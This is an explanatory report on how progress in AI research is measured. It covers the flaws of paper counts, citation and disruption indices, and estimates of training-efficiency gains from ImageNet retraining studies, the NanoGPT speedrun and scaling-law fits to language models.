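AI researchers usually demonstrate progress with a table in which their new method beats the old ones. The comparison is fair only if they put as much effort into the old methods as the new one. Every training method has settings, called hyperparameters, such as how far to shift the parameters at each step, and the choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method. A researcher who tunes a new method for weeks and runs the old one with its default settings will often find an improvement that comes from the tuning rather than the method.

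In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested claims of progress in metric learning, where a network learns to place pictures of similar things close together. Papers from the previous four years had claimed large advances, often more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave and colleagues found that some papers had used a stronger network for their new method than the old methods had used, and that some had tuned their settings on the test data. When they gave every method the same network and the same automated search for good settings, the improvements over the years were "marginal at best", which a count of the papers would not have shown.

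Transformers had a similar history. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many of the changes that researchers had proposed since 2017, using one shared codebase and the same language tasks. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. The few that helped included gated activation functions, which change the simple calculation inside each layer and later became standard in large language models. So only a small share of the papers contained real progress, and counting papers could not have shown which ones.

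More recent tests have reached similar results. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) tested methods for speeding up language model training, such as skipping parts of the network or choosing the most useful examples. The gains vanished when they compared these methods with ordinary training that had the same computing budget and steadily reduced its step size to zero by the end. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimizers, the rules that decide how to adjust a model's parameters. Inventors of new optimizers had often claimed that they made training 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the usual choice. When each optimizer was carefully tuned, the advantage shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times for a model with 8 billion parameters.

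These replications covered methods that other researchers cared enough about to test, so they may not represent all AI papers. They also do not show that the original researchers were careless, because a method can help in one setting and fail in another. But a paper count rises by one when a paper proposes a method, and by one again when a later paper finds the method useless.

### Adoption and secrecy

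Some ideas reach working systems without a paper. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced an optimizer called Muon in a blog post in December 2024, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of it in 2025 to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Databases of scholarly papers do not normally include blog posts, so they would have missed Muon until others wrote papers about it.

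Other ideas stay inside companies. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, training compute, dataset and training method, citing competition and safety. In May 2023, The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that February to share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and stricter internal review. Both newspapers relied on current or former employees, and the number of papers held back by these rules is not public.

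The delay can be visible when another developer publishes first. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not describe the training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained a similar model, R1. Dating the idea from DeepSeek's paper would place it at least four months too late, and more if OpenAI had been using the method internally before announcing o1.

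Stanford HAI attributed 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 to industry, 19 in 2022 and 6 in 2024. Meanwhile, industry's share of the models on Epoch AI's "notable" list grew, reaching 87 of 95 in 2025. The fall in papers overstates how far companies have withdrawn from publishing. Google alone had authors on seven of the 2024 papers, so the figure of six must exclude papers that company researchers wrote with universities. Some of the decline may come from companies collaborating more.

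The evidence of secrecy is firmer for the models themselves. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and made that code open source for only four. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as came without any. Without the code, other researchers can test a finished model but cannot easily find out which method made it better.

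Paper counts miss ideas that companies keep secret, but they may also be inflated by authors who use language models to write papers with few ideas. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so they may not cancel out. Secrecy also affects comparisons between countries. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish detailed reports on their models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States disclose little about their largest ones. Some of China's lead in AI papers could therefore reflect what its companies choose to publish, though companies write only a small share of papers in either country.

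### Weighting papers by citations

The most common way to improve a plain paper count is to give more weight to highly cited papers. This addresses the count's worst fault, which is that it treats the Transformer paper, with well over 100,000 citations, the same as the majority of papers, which get few. But researchers also cite papers to give background, credit a dataset, or criticise. The metric learning papers whose gains shrank under fair testing had still gathered citations, because later researchers compared their own methods against them.

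Citations also take years to accumulate. Stanford HAI warns that its top-100 lists can change as citations come in, and the newest list in its 2026 report covers 2024. Citation habits may be changing too. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted language models cited slightly younger works and were 11.9% more likely to cite books, although they again dated adoption by the first flagged abstract. If researchers increasingly use software to find references, citation patterns may shift because the software has changed.

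A top-100 list can help show who does the influential work, but not whether that work is speeding up, because it has 100 places every year regardless of how much the field advances. It also leaves out work that companies keep secret, since there is no published paper to cite.

### The disruption index

The disruption index, a more ambitious repair, tries to separate papers that change a field's direction from those that extend existing work. Funk and Owen-Smith proposed it for patents in 2017, and others soon applied it to papers. A paper's index is (A − B) / (A + B + C), where A counts later papers that cite it but none of its references, B counts those that cite both it and at least one of its references, and C counts those that cite its references but not the paper. A score near 1 means that later authors treat the paper as a new starting point, and a score near −1 means that they cite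 it together with the work it built on. A paper with A = 60, B = 20 and C = 20 scores 0.4.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, calculated the disruption index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010 the average for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field they examined. If that is right, the typical paper changed its field much less as the number of papers grew, and paper counts don't show this decline.

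In *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues traced the decline to missing records. If the database lists no references for a paper, B and C are both zero, and the paper scores 1 as long as it has at least one citation. Such entries were common among older papers and became rarer over time. Holst and colleagues found that this change accounted for the reported decline, and that most of these papers did have references that the database had missed. Funk and his colleagues replied that the decline remains after they take those records into account. The dispute continues, and the measure is a weak basis for judging progress in AI because its main result depends on how researchers treat gaps in a database.

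The index has further problems when applied to AI. Park and colleagues counted citations over the five years after publication, so a paper from 2024 would not have a score until 2029, by which time developers may have replaced the method it describes. Many AI papers in OpenAlex have no country listed, and an analyst using it would need to check how many also lack references. The index also measures only how later authors cite a paper, so an idea that makes training ten times cheaper could score as a minor contribution if it extends earlier work.

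### Counting authors instead of papers

Counting people instead of papers can avoid much of the inflation caused by papers becoming easier to write. A researcher who uses a language model to write eight papers instead of four still counts as one author. Azad and Banu counted each author once per conference per year, so the extra papers from the 250 or more people who published at least five each at NeurIPS 2023 don't raise their count. Counting people also tracks research effort more closely than counting papers does.

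Author counts have their own gaps. Adding up Azad and Banu's figures across conferences would count someone who published at three of them three times. A doctor who helped with one paper on medical images counts as much as a full-time machine learning researcher. Papers may also list people who contributed little, and Azad and Banu doubt that anyone can contribute substantially to 25 papers at one conference in a year. Most seriously, engineers at companies that do not publish are never counted. Author counts reasonably measure how many people take part in open research, but they cover the least public laboratories poorly.

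### What the counts still track

The best defence of the counts is that they can be useful without being accurate, as long as they are off by the same factor every year. If one AI paper in fifty contains a useful new idea each year, there are fifty times as many papers as useful ideas, but both grow at the same rate. Stanford HAI recommends the counts for much the same reason.

The assumption that a consistent share of papers contain useful ideas is easier to defend for the years before 2023. Even then, that share may have fallen because ideas became harder to find, as happened in chip research. Since 2023, the amount of work behind a paper has changed, and arXiv has changed its rules several times in a year.

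AI's share of papers is a more reliable measure than the total number of AI papers. AI accounted for 40.9% of all computer science papers in OpenAlex in 2024, and that figure would be unaffected if language models had inflated every subject equally, though they probably inflated some more than others. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an analysis of 1.1 million papers up to September 2024, in which signs of AI-written text grew fastest in computer science. These signs were also more common in crowded research areas, in shorter papers and among authors who post often. This suggests that paper counts exaggerate the growth of topics that were already popular, although the direction of the trend is probably still right.

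In the past, the counts have shown where the field was heading, though a little late, but not how much better its methods had become. In Krenn and colleagues' network of concepts, for example, "neural network" rose to first place three years after AlexNet.

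## How is algorithmic efficiency measured on a fixed task?

Researchers measured efficiency gains in chess programs and planning software before they measured them in neural networks. For image recognition, the best-studied case in AI, one study found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, and another found that it doubled every 9 months. Both figures depend on seemingly minor choices, such as which target score to use and how long to run the old method.

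### Before neural networks

In a 2013 survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace examined algorithmic progress in six areas: game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (planning problems such as scheduling), machine learning, and SAT solving (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions). According to Hernandez and Brown, she found that better algorithms had produced gains 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware, mostly in small steps.

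Grace's estimates required a good deal of judgement. For chess and Go, she used published studies to estimate how many rating points a program gains when its computer doubles in speed. She then calculated the gain to expect from Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, and credited the rest of the improvement to software. Any error in the estimated gain per doubling therefore affected the software figure. Grace suggested treating the results as optimistic, partly because people notice the problems that are improving fast. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites a wider survey that supports her caution, in which Sherry and Thompson (2021) reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 papers and found that around half of all families of algorithms had improved little or not at all.

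Robert Bixby's 2012 series on optimisation software needed less judgement. It covers mixed-integer problems, which ask for the best solution when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on a route. Companies had sold programs for these problems for decades, so he could compare old and new releases of two of them, CPLEX and Gurobi, on the same hardware. He used 1,892 real problems from universities and industry. The total time to solve them halved about every 13 months for 21 years, a total speed-up of several hundred thousand times. Moore's law gave a speed-up of about 1,500 times over the same period.

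Bixby was the chief executive of Gurobi and designed the benchmark himself, so he had a reason to want a large speedup. But he recorded 30,000 seconds (about eight hours) for any problem a release had not solved by then, which made the weaker, older releases look faster than they were. Koch and colleagues, whose work Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, later found much slower progress between 2001 and 2020. Algorithms for mixed-integer problems became about 50 times faster, doubling in speed every three and a half years, while hardware became about 20 times faster. The two studies cover different years, but the gap between their results is a reason not to assume that a rate measured on one set of tests holds for another.

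An analyst can compare two releases of this software by running time alone, because both search for the same best plan. Comparing neural networks also requires choosing a score.

### The 44-fold gain in image recognition

Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet as the target. They took 15 later networks, trained most of them from public code with its suggested settings, and counted how many epochs, or passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, each needed to match AlexNet. They multiplied the operations per image by the images per epoch and the number of epochs to get the total operations used in training.

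AlexNet uses 0.77 billion operations to process one image. Training on that image takes about three times as many, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the parameters. Over 90 epochs of 1.28 million images, this totals 266 petaFLOP. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network from Google, uses 0.39 billion operations per image and needed only four epochs, for a total of 6 petaFLOP, 44 times less. Hernandez and Brown label these totals "teraflop/s-days", but their inputs give these numbers only in petaFLOP, though the ratio is the same in either unit.

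They kept only the cheapest network at each date, which left six.

| Network | Year | Billion operations per image | Epochs to match AlexNet | Total petaFLOP | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.77 | 90 | 266 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 2.00 | 8 | 61 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 0.57 | 11 | 24 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 0.14 | 24 | 13 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 0.14 | 20 | 11 | 25× |
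| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 0.39 | 4 | 6 | 44× |

On the trend through these points, efficiency doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

Some famous networks are missing from the table because, although they were more accurate, they needed more compute than an earlier network to reach AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed 368 petaFLOP to reach AlexNet's level, more than AlexNet did. ResNet-50, one of the most influential designs in the field, needed 119 petaFLOP, while the earlier GoogLeNet needed half of that.

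The total gain is the product of the gains from needing fewer epochs (passes through the training data) and fewer operations per epoch. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half as many operations per epoch, for a total gain of 44×. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer epochs but 2.6 times as many operations per epoch, so its total gain was only 4.3×. ShuffleNet needed about four times fewer epochs and 5.5 times fewer operations per epoch.

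The gain is harder to attribute to particular ideas. Hernandez and Brown credit five, but they ran only a few ablations (experiments that remove one component to measure its contribution) and relied largely on the inventors' claims. One of the five is batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Its inventors reported a 14-fold efficiency gain on an earlier network. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without it, the network didn't learn at all, so they couldn't measure its share of the gain. Another part of the gain came from network size, as shrinking a ResNet-50 to suit the easier target made it 2.1 times more efficient.

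### What moves the number

Every gain in the table is measured against AlexNet's 90 epochs of training, a length the original team chose. The network had already reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, 0.3 points below its final score. If the team had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30× instead of 44×. They report this and say they saw no simple way around it.

The learning rate, which sets how far training shifts the parameters at each step, matters even more. The usual schedule cut it tenfold at fixed points in training. Many networks passed AlexNet's score at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut, so the measurement depended heavily on the schedule. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 and hardly changed the networks' final accuracy.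 The learning-rate schedule is part of the training method, so it is fair to count it, but the 44× therefore does not measure better network designs alone.

The last point on the trend has a similar weakness. EfficientNet's four epochs come from a run that its developers did for the study, in which they shortened the warm-up from five epochs to one. The warm-up is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. With the usual five-epoch warm-up, the network would still have been warming up at epoch four. Without EfficientNet, the series would end in 2018 at 25×.

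Other choices probably made the gain look smaller. The newer networks used settings suited to their final accuracy, so tuning those settings for the early part of training could only have reduced their compute. As far as Hernandez and Brown could tell, the copy of AlexNet also started from better initial parameter values than the original. They think 44× is more likely too low than too high, mainly because it leaves out the progress that made AlexNet's score possible.

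To check their choice of threshold, Hernandez and Brown tried a harder one, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of roughly 93%. EfficientNet reached it with 10 times less compute than ResNet-50 had needed about four years earlier, which means efficiency doubled every 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months they had found for AlexNet-level accuracy, because they had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the threshold.

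### A statistical estimate, and the choice of threshold

Erdil and Besiroglu worried about this too, and avoided choosing a threshold for their main estimate. They extended an existing dataset of 124 ImageNet models without retraining any models. They used the accuracy each paper reported and estimated training compute mostly from the network's design and the length of training. They left out later copies of older models and models designed by automated search.

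They then fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on an effective compute budget and an effective data budget. It multiplies two terms, one for each budget, so that plenty of compute cannot make up for a severe shortage of data. Each budget grows with the resource itself and also with the calendar year, to capture improving methods. The fitted compute budget is

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute),

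where compute is relative to AlexNet's and the logarithm is natural. One more year adds 0.159 to the budget, and so does multiplying compute by about 2.8. The fitted equation therefore treats a year of better methods as worth 2.8 times the compute, which corresponds to a doubling about every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to 100 resampled versions of their data, the average doubling time was 8.95 months, which is the figure they report.

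The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 months, so it includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. The equation assumes that methods improved at the same rate every year, because there were too few early models to test anything more flexible. The yearly gain in data efficiency was too small to distinguish from zero, so nearly all of the measured improvement was in compute efficiency.

Erdil and Besiroglu used the same equation to estimate how much of the accuracy gain from one well-known model to another came from better methods, more compute and more data. Each share depends on the order in which the calculation changes these three factors, so they averaged over all possible orders. Better methods account for 65% of the gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but only 25% of the gain from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later model that used far more compute and data.

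In an appendix, they estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given top-1 accuracy halves, for five different accuracies. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first guess is right. AlexNet's is about 63%.

| Threshold (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

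An analyst could report a rate of progress more than ten times as high by choosing a threshold of 88% instead of 60%. Nearly all of that difference comes from the last row, since the halving time falls by less than a third between 60% and 84%. A threshold of 88% is a little above the best recent models trained without extra data. Older methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach it, so any method that does looks enormously better. Thresholds near the record at the time are therefore less trustworthy. ResNet-50's score of about 76% lies between 60% and 84%, which may be why the two thresholds that Hernandez and Brown tried gave such similar answers.

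The same table makes it hard to explain why the two studies disagree. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that AlexNet's easy threshold held down the earlier estimate, but their own halving time near AlexNet's level is still under eight months, half of Hernandez and Brown's. They also point to faster software libraries, which could speed up a retrained AlexNet without anyone noticing. But a faster library shortens training without changing the number of operations, and both studies mostly counted operations. One study copied the old models and the other took them from the original papers, which seems a likelier source of the disagreement, but nobody has tested this.

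### Translation, games and reinforcement learning

Hernandez and Brown found faster efficiency gains outside image recognition, but from much less evidence. They calculated that the Transformer needed 61 times less compute than an older system to reach the same score in English-to-French translation. The older system had used about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the Transformer's full training run used 3.3 × 10¹⁸, or 12 times fewer. According to its inventors, the Transformer matched the older score about 20% of the way through that run, which reduces the compute by another factor of five. A similar calculation against Google's 2016 translation system gives a ninefold reduction in one year.

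For the board game Go, Hernandez and Brown compared two programs from DeepMind. AlphaZero needed about an eighth of the compute that AlphaGo Zero had needed a year earlier to reach the same strength. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its system, OpenAI Five, to the same skill with a fifth of the compute, two months after the original had finished training. The original had trained for ten months while the game's makers changed its rules about every two weeks, so some of its compute went to adjusting to the changes. Hernandez and Brown warn that a single laboratory's gain over a few months differs from a whole field's gain over seven years.

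Systems like these use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards. Practice may be the scarce resource, since a robot arm can make only so many attempts in a day. Florian Dorner's *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) therefore counted samples, the steps of interaction with the game or simulator, using published training curves to find how many each algorithm needed to reach a given score. He found that sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months on Atari video games. On simulated robot control, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the program received exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when it had only camera images. The ranges reflect the choice of task and score. An algorithm can use fewer samples by doing more calculation on each one, so a gain in sample efficiency does not necessarily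 reduce the compute needed.

### Contests with fixed conditions

Studies of old models rely on an analyst to reproduce and tune them fairly. In a contest, the organisers set the target and rules beforehand, and each competitor has a strong incentive to tune their own entry well. The organisers' choice of what to hold fixed then determines what the result measures.

DAWNBench, which Stanford researchers announced in 2017, included a ranking by the cost of the rented computing needed to reach about 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The first entry cost $2,323. Within a year of the announcement, according to Hernandez and Brown, the cost had fallen to $12.60, or 184 times less. They found only a tenfold fall in operations at the same accuracy over about four years, so most of the saving probably came from other sources. They list newer chips, cheaper cloud services and running chips closer to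 their full rated speed. The 184-fold fall in cost therefore cannot be read as progress in algorithms. DAWNBench stopped taking entries in 2020 in favour of MLPerf, a larger industry benchmark, so it has no 2026 ranking.

AlgoPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, compares training algorithms while keeping the network, data and hardware fixed. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues describe its first competition in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*. The winner is the algorithm that reaches the target scores soonest over a range of tasks, so an algorithm that works only on images will do badly. The eight main tasks include speech recognition, translation, predicting clicks on advertisements and reconstructing MRI scans.

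The rules also cover tuning, which has spoiled many comparisons in published papers. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes two versions of the rules. In the first, an entrant may try several settings in parallel (five in practice) and the fastest counts, but the range of settings must be the same for every task. In the second, the entrant gets a single run, and any time spent tuning counts toward the measured time.

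The first competition drew 18 submissions from 10 teams, with results published in 2024. A version of the optimizer Shampoo won the category that allowed outside tuning, training about 28% faster than the organisers' baseline, and Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning category. These gains are far smaller than the 44× gain because the contest excludes nearly everything else that people improve. Even in this contest, training times reflect one team's implementation of an algorithm on one kind of chip. MLCommons keeps a separate leaderboard for each version, but the leaderboards rank entries against one another and don't measure a yearly rate of progress.

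### The NanoGPT speedrun

The contest with the richest record is the NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan has hosted since 2024. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) describes the rules. Competitors race to train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A loss of 3.28 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27, on a geometric average. Competitors may change almost anything except the training text, but they must run their entry enough times to show that it didn't reach the target by luck.

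The first entry, a 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes. By January 2025 the record was just under three minutes. That run reached the target after training on 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, so nearly all of the 15-fold speed-up came from learning more from each token rather than from processing tokens faster. EfficientNet's gain also came mostly from learning more from each training example.

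METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, which cut the time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. In June the record fell again, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds according to a social media post by Wang (2026), bringing the total speed-up to about 35-fold. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) credits the June record to the company's automated research system.

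A 31-fold gain in 22 months is a doubling every four to five months, far faster than anything in image recognition, but much of it came from applying existing discoveries. METR sorted the records with the help of an AI model and found that ideas taken directly from existing papers or software accounted for a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas for 3-fold and ideas invented in the contest for only 1.6-fold. Karpathy's 2024 code reproduced a model from 2019, so the early competitors could add five years of other people's discoveries within months.

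*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2. That gives about 1.6× a year, or a doubling every year and a half, close to the rate for image recognition. The estimate depends on Karpathy's code being representative of 2019 methods. It also excludes gains from better training text, because the rules hold the text fixed. When Gundlach added a rough tenfold gain for better text and better use of it, the rate rose to 2.2× a year.

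Training time also falls when engineering improves but the method stays the same. Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the operations behind each record and concluded that everything other than fewer operations contributed only about 1.1× between 2024 and 2026. The list of records suggests that this is slightly low, unless other changes slowed the hardware down. A PyTorch upgrade cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes, and a less precise number format cut it from 8.2 to 7.8, which together make nearly 1.15×. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) splits a later group of improvements by type and attributes about 9 of the 28 seconds saved to engineering. Still, both 1.1× and 1.15× are small compared with a 31-fold gain.

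Untimed work has become more important as the times have shrunk. Before the timed run, the software spends about five minutes preparing the code, longer than the training itself. One setting saved around three seconds of training but added some 25 minutes of untimed preparation, and Jordan banned it after the 21st record. When he retimed that record under the new rules, it went from 2.93 minutes to 3.00 with no change in the method. Another entrant finished in 2.77 minutes by dividing the text into tokens differently, but the result did not count because the rules don't allow changes to the tokens.

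The leaderboard shows only successful attempts, so it understates the work behind them. It can also count fixing a mistake as progress. For example, METR describes an AI agent that found a setting the software had been silently ignoring for months. Since everyone is tuning for one small model and one score, some of the tricks won't carry over to larger models, as Jordan concedes.

A separate track of the speedrun allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, and counts training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that, in summer 2026, the tuned baseline needed 3,290 steps in the company's own tests, and the latest claimed record, which the organisers had not yet accepted, was 2,600. This is a reduction by a factor of 1.27 from a baseline that already used Muon. Steps are simple to count and don't depend on the hardware, but an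 optimizer that does more work in each step can set a record and still take longer to train the model.

Prime Intellect also ran AI agents on this track 153 times, without internet access, using 18 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved the best result, 2,726 steps. The agents' winning ideas all resembled methods already in the literature. Claude Fable 5 spent 8.7 days on eight chips to find its recipe, but that time doesn't count towards the record.

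## How fast has training efficiency improved for language models?

The NanoGPT speedrun tracks one very small model. For the large language models that companies sell, estimates of the yearly efficiency gain vary much more. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites figures from 3× to 60× a year. In two years, a developer could match today's model with a ninth of the training compute at 3×, or a 3,600th at 60×. The estimates differ partly because the studies cover different years and do not all measure the same thing, and partly because they have so little data that a few models can decide the result.

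### Why nobody retrains the large models

Hernandez and Brown could retrain old image networks because each run was cheap. Training one of the largest language models is very expensive, and a fair comparison would need several such runs. For example, Ho writes in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI that we can't tell from the released models how well GPT-4 would have done with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day.

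Analysts therefore work from the models that companies happen to have released. For each one they need its training compute, its release date and a measure of its capability. Many developers keep the compute secret, so analysts often rely on rough estimates. Capability is hard to compare over long periods because benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and the scores stop rising. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which GPT-2 would score zero, and WinoGrande, an older common-sense test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score nearly full marks. Analysts could not use either test to compare GPT-2 with o3.

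Analysts turn these data into a yearly rate in two ways. Ho calls the simpler one "lines on a graph". The analyst picks a level of capability, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to those models' compute over time. The slope is the rate of progress.

The other approach, which Erdil and Besiroglu used for image recognition, is to fit one formula to all the models at once and count any improvement not explained by added compute as progress in methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the part of economic growth not explained by more workers and machines. Both estimates have the same weakness, since the unexplained part also includes the effects of anything the analyst leaves out or measures badly.

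### Catch-up and frontier progress

The line through the models that used the least compute measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is how much more capability the leading developers get from a given amount of compute by using better methods. It is harder to measure because it depends on comparisons with training runs that nobody did, such as a very large one with old methods.

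Catch-up progress can be faster than frontier progress because followers know that the capability is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the outputs of the model they are chasing. But frontier progress can be faster if returns to compute diminish steeply, since without better methods the leaders' next step might take an enormous amount of compute. Published estimates often mix the two rates, although a regulator needs the catch-up rate to estimate when many groups will be able to train a dangerous model, and a forecaster needs the frontier rate to predict the abilities of the best models.

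### The 2024 estimate: about 3× a year

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who gathered about 410 models from 226 papers and found the details they needed for 231 of the models. They avoided saturated benchmarks by using loss, the same measure of next-token prediction used in the speedrun. Researchers had reported loss for many years on the same three collections of text, two from Wikipedia and an older one called the Penn Treebank. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers wouldn't dominate.

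They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. This one came from researchers at DeepMind in 2022. It adds an error that shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows to an error that shrinks as the number of training tokens, D, grows. Ho and colleagues let each error also shrink by a constant percentage a year:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b × t),

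where L is the loss, t is the date in years and the other letters are constants to estimate. (The original formula also has a fixed loss that no model can remove. They left it out because they could not estimate it well, and it hardly changed the results.)

In this formula, one year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters, N, by e^(a/α) and the amount of training text, D, by e^(b/β). The published best-fit values are a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040, so a year of progress is worth 6% more parameters and about 2.5 times as much text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the yearly gain in compute is about 2.6×. When Ho and colleagues refitted the model to resampled data, the median halving time for the compute needed was 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or 2.7× a year.

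The split between parameters and text is much less certain than the total. Neither yearly term is clearly different from zero on its own, and when one is higher in a resampling, the other is lower. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the model, and the ten that best predicted held-out data gave a combined halving time of 7.8 months, though with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Based on trend lines, the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, and the compute needed to match DeepMind's larger Gopher halved every 6.9 months. For Megatron-LM, an Nvidia model from 2019, it halved only every 14.9 months. The choice of model to match changed the halving time by up to a factor of 2.5.

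If the estimated rate held throughout, better methods would have been equivalent to using about 22,000 times more compute between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues urge caution partly because no comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. However, early researchers rarely trained very large models, so such a gain might not be visible even if it were real. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so bigger training runs still explain most of the improvement. The Transformer alone was equivalent to 7.2× more compute (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×), or nearly two years of average progress.

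Some of the measured gain may come from the way researchers ran the tests. Newer models can use more of the preceding text when they predict the next word, which lowers their loss. By a rough calculation, this could reduce loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as better algorithms do. Whether to subtract this effect is debatable, because better algorithms made it possible to handle long passages.

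The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a rate of roughly 2× to 6× a year, which almost exactly matches the interval from Ho and colleagues when converted to an annual rate. Ho has since recalculated his study's interval from updated data, and his essay now gives 1.5× to 64×, with the central estimate still at 3×. The study covers only pre-training and ends in 2023.

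### Newer models on a combined scale

To follow models after 2023, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts different benchmarks on one scale. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with at least four benchmarks per model. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that the score follows an S-shaped curve in C − D. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The method can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, provided that enough other models have scores on both. It estimates a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

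The next step assumes that C = k × log(compute) + b, where k is how much capability rises with log(compute) and b is the quality of a model's methods. To estimate k, the analysts needed models built in the same way with different amounts of compute. They had enough data for only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. This implies a yearly efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

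Because k appears in an exponent, small errors in it change the estimated rate a lot. The estimate is 5× a year from the Llama family, 4× from Llama 2, and 20× from Llama 3.1. The uncertainty across all three ranges from 1× (no progress) to 50×. The analysts suspect the Llama 3.1 figure is wrong but found no good reason to exclude it. They also tried other ways of estimating the rate from the same data.

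| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate (k from Llama families, most capable models) | 6× | 1×–50× |
| k from Llama families, models with the best methods for their date | 9× | 3×–40× |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1×–6.5× |
| k from all models, models with the best methods for their date | 3.5× | 2.6×–4.8× |
| One regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7×–40× |
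| Lines on a graph, ten levels of capability | 10× (median) | 2×–400× |

The estimates of 2.7× and 3.5× have the narrowest ranges but also a known bias. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted to capability against compute across all models is too steep and attributes some of the gain from methods to compute. Including the date in the regression is meant to separate the two effects, but this is difficult because compute and methods improved together. That regression implies a k of about 0.12, against 0.22 for the line through all models, and this difference alone changes the answer from about 3× to 20×.

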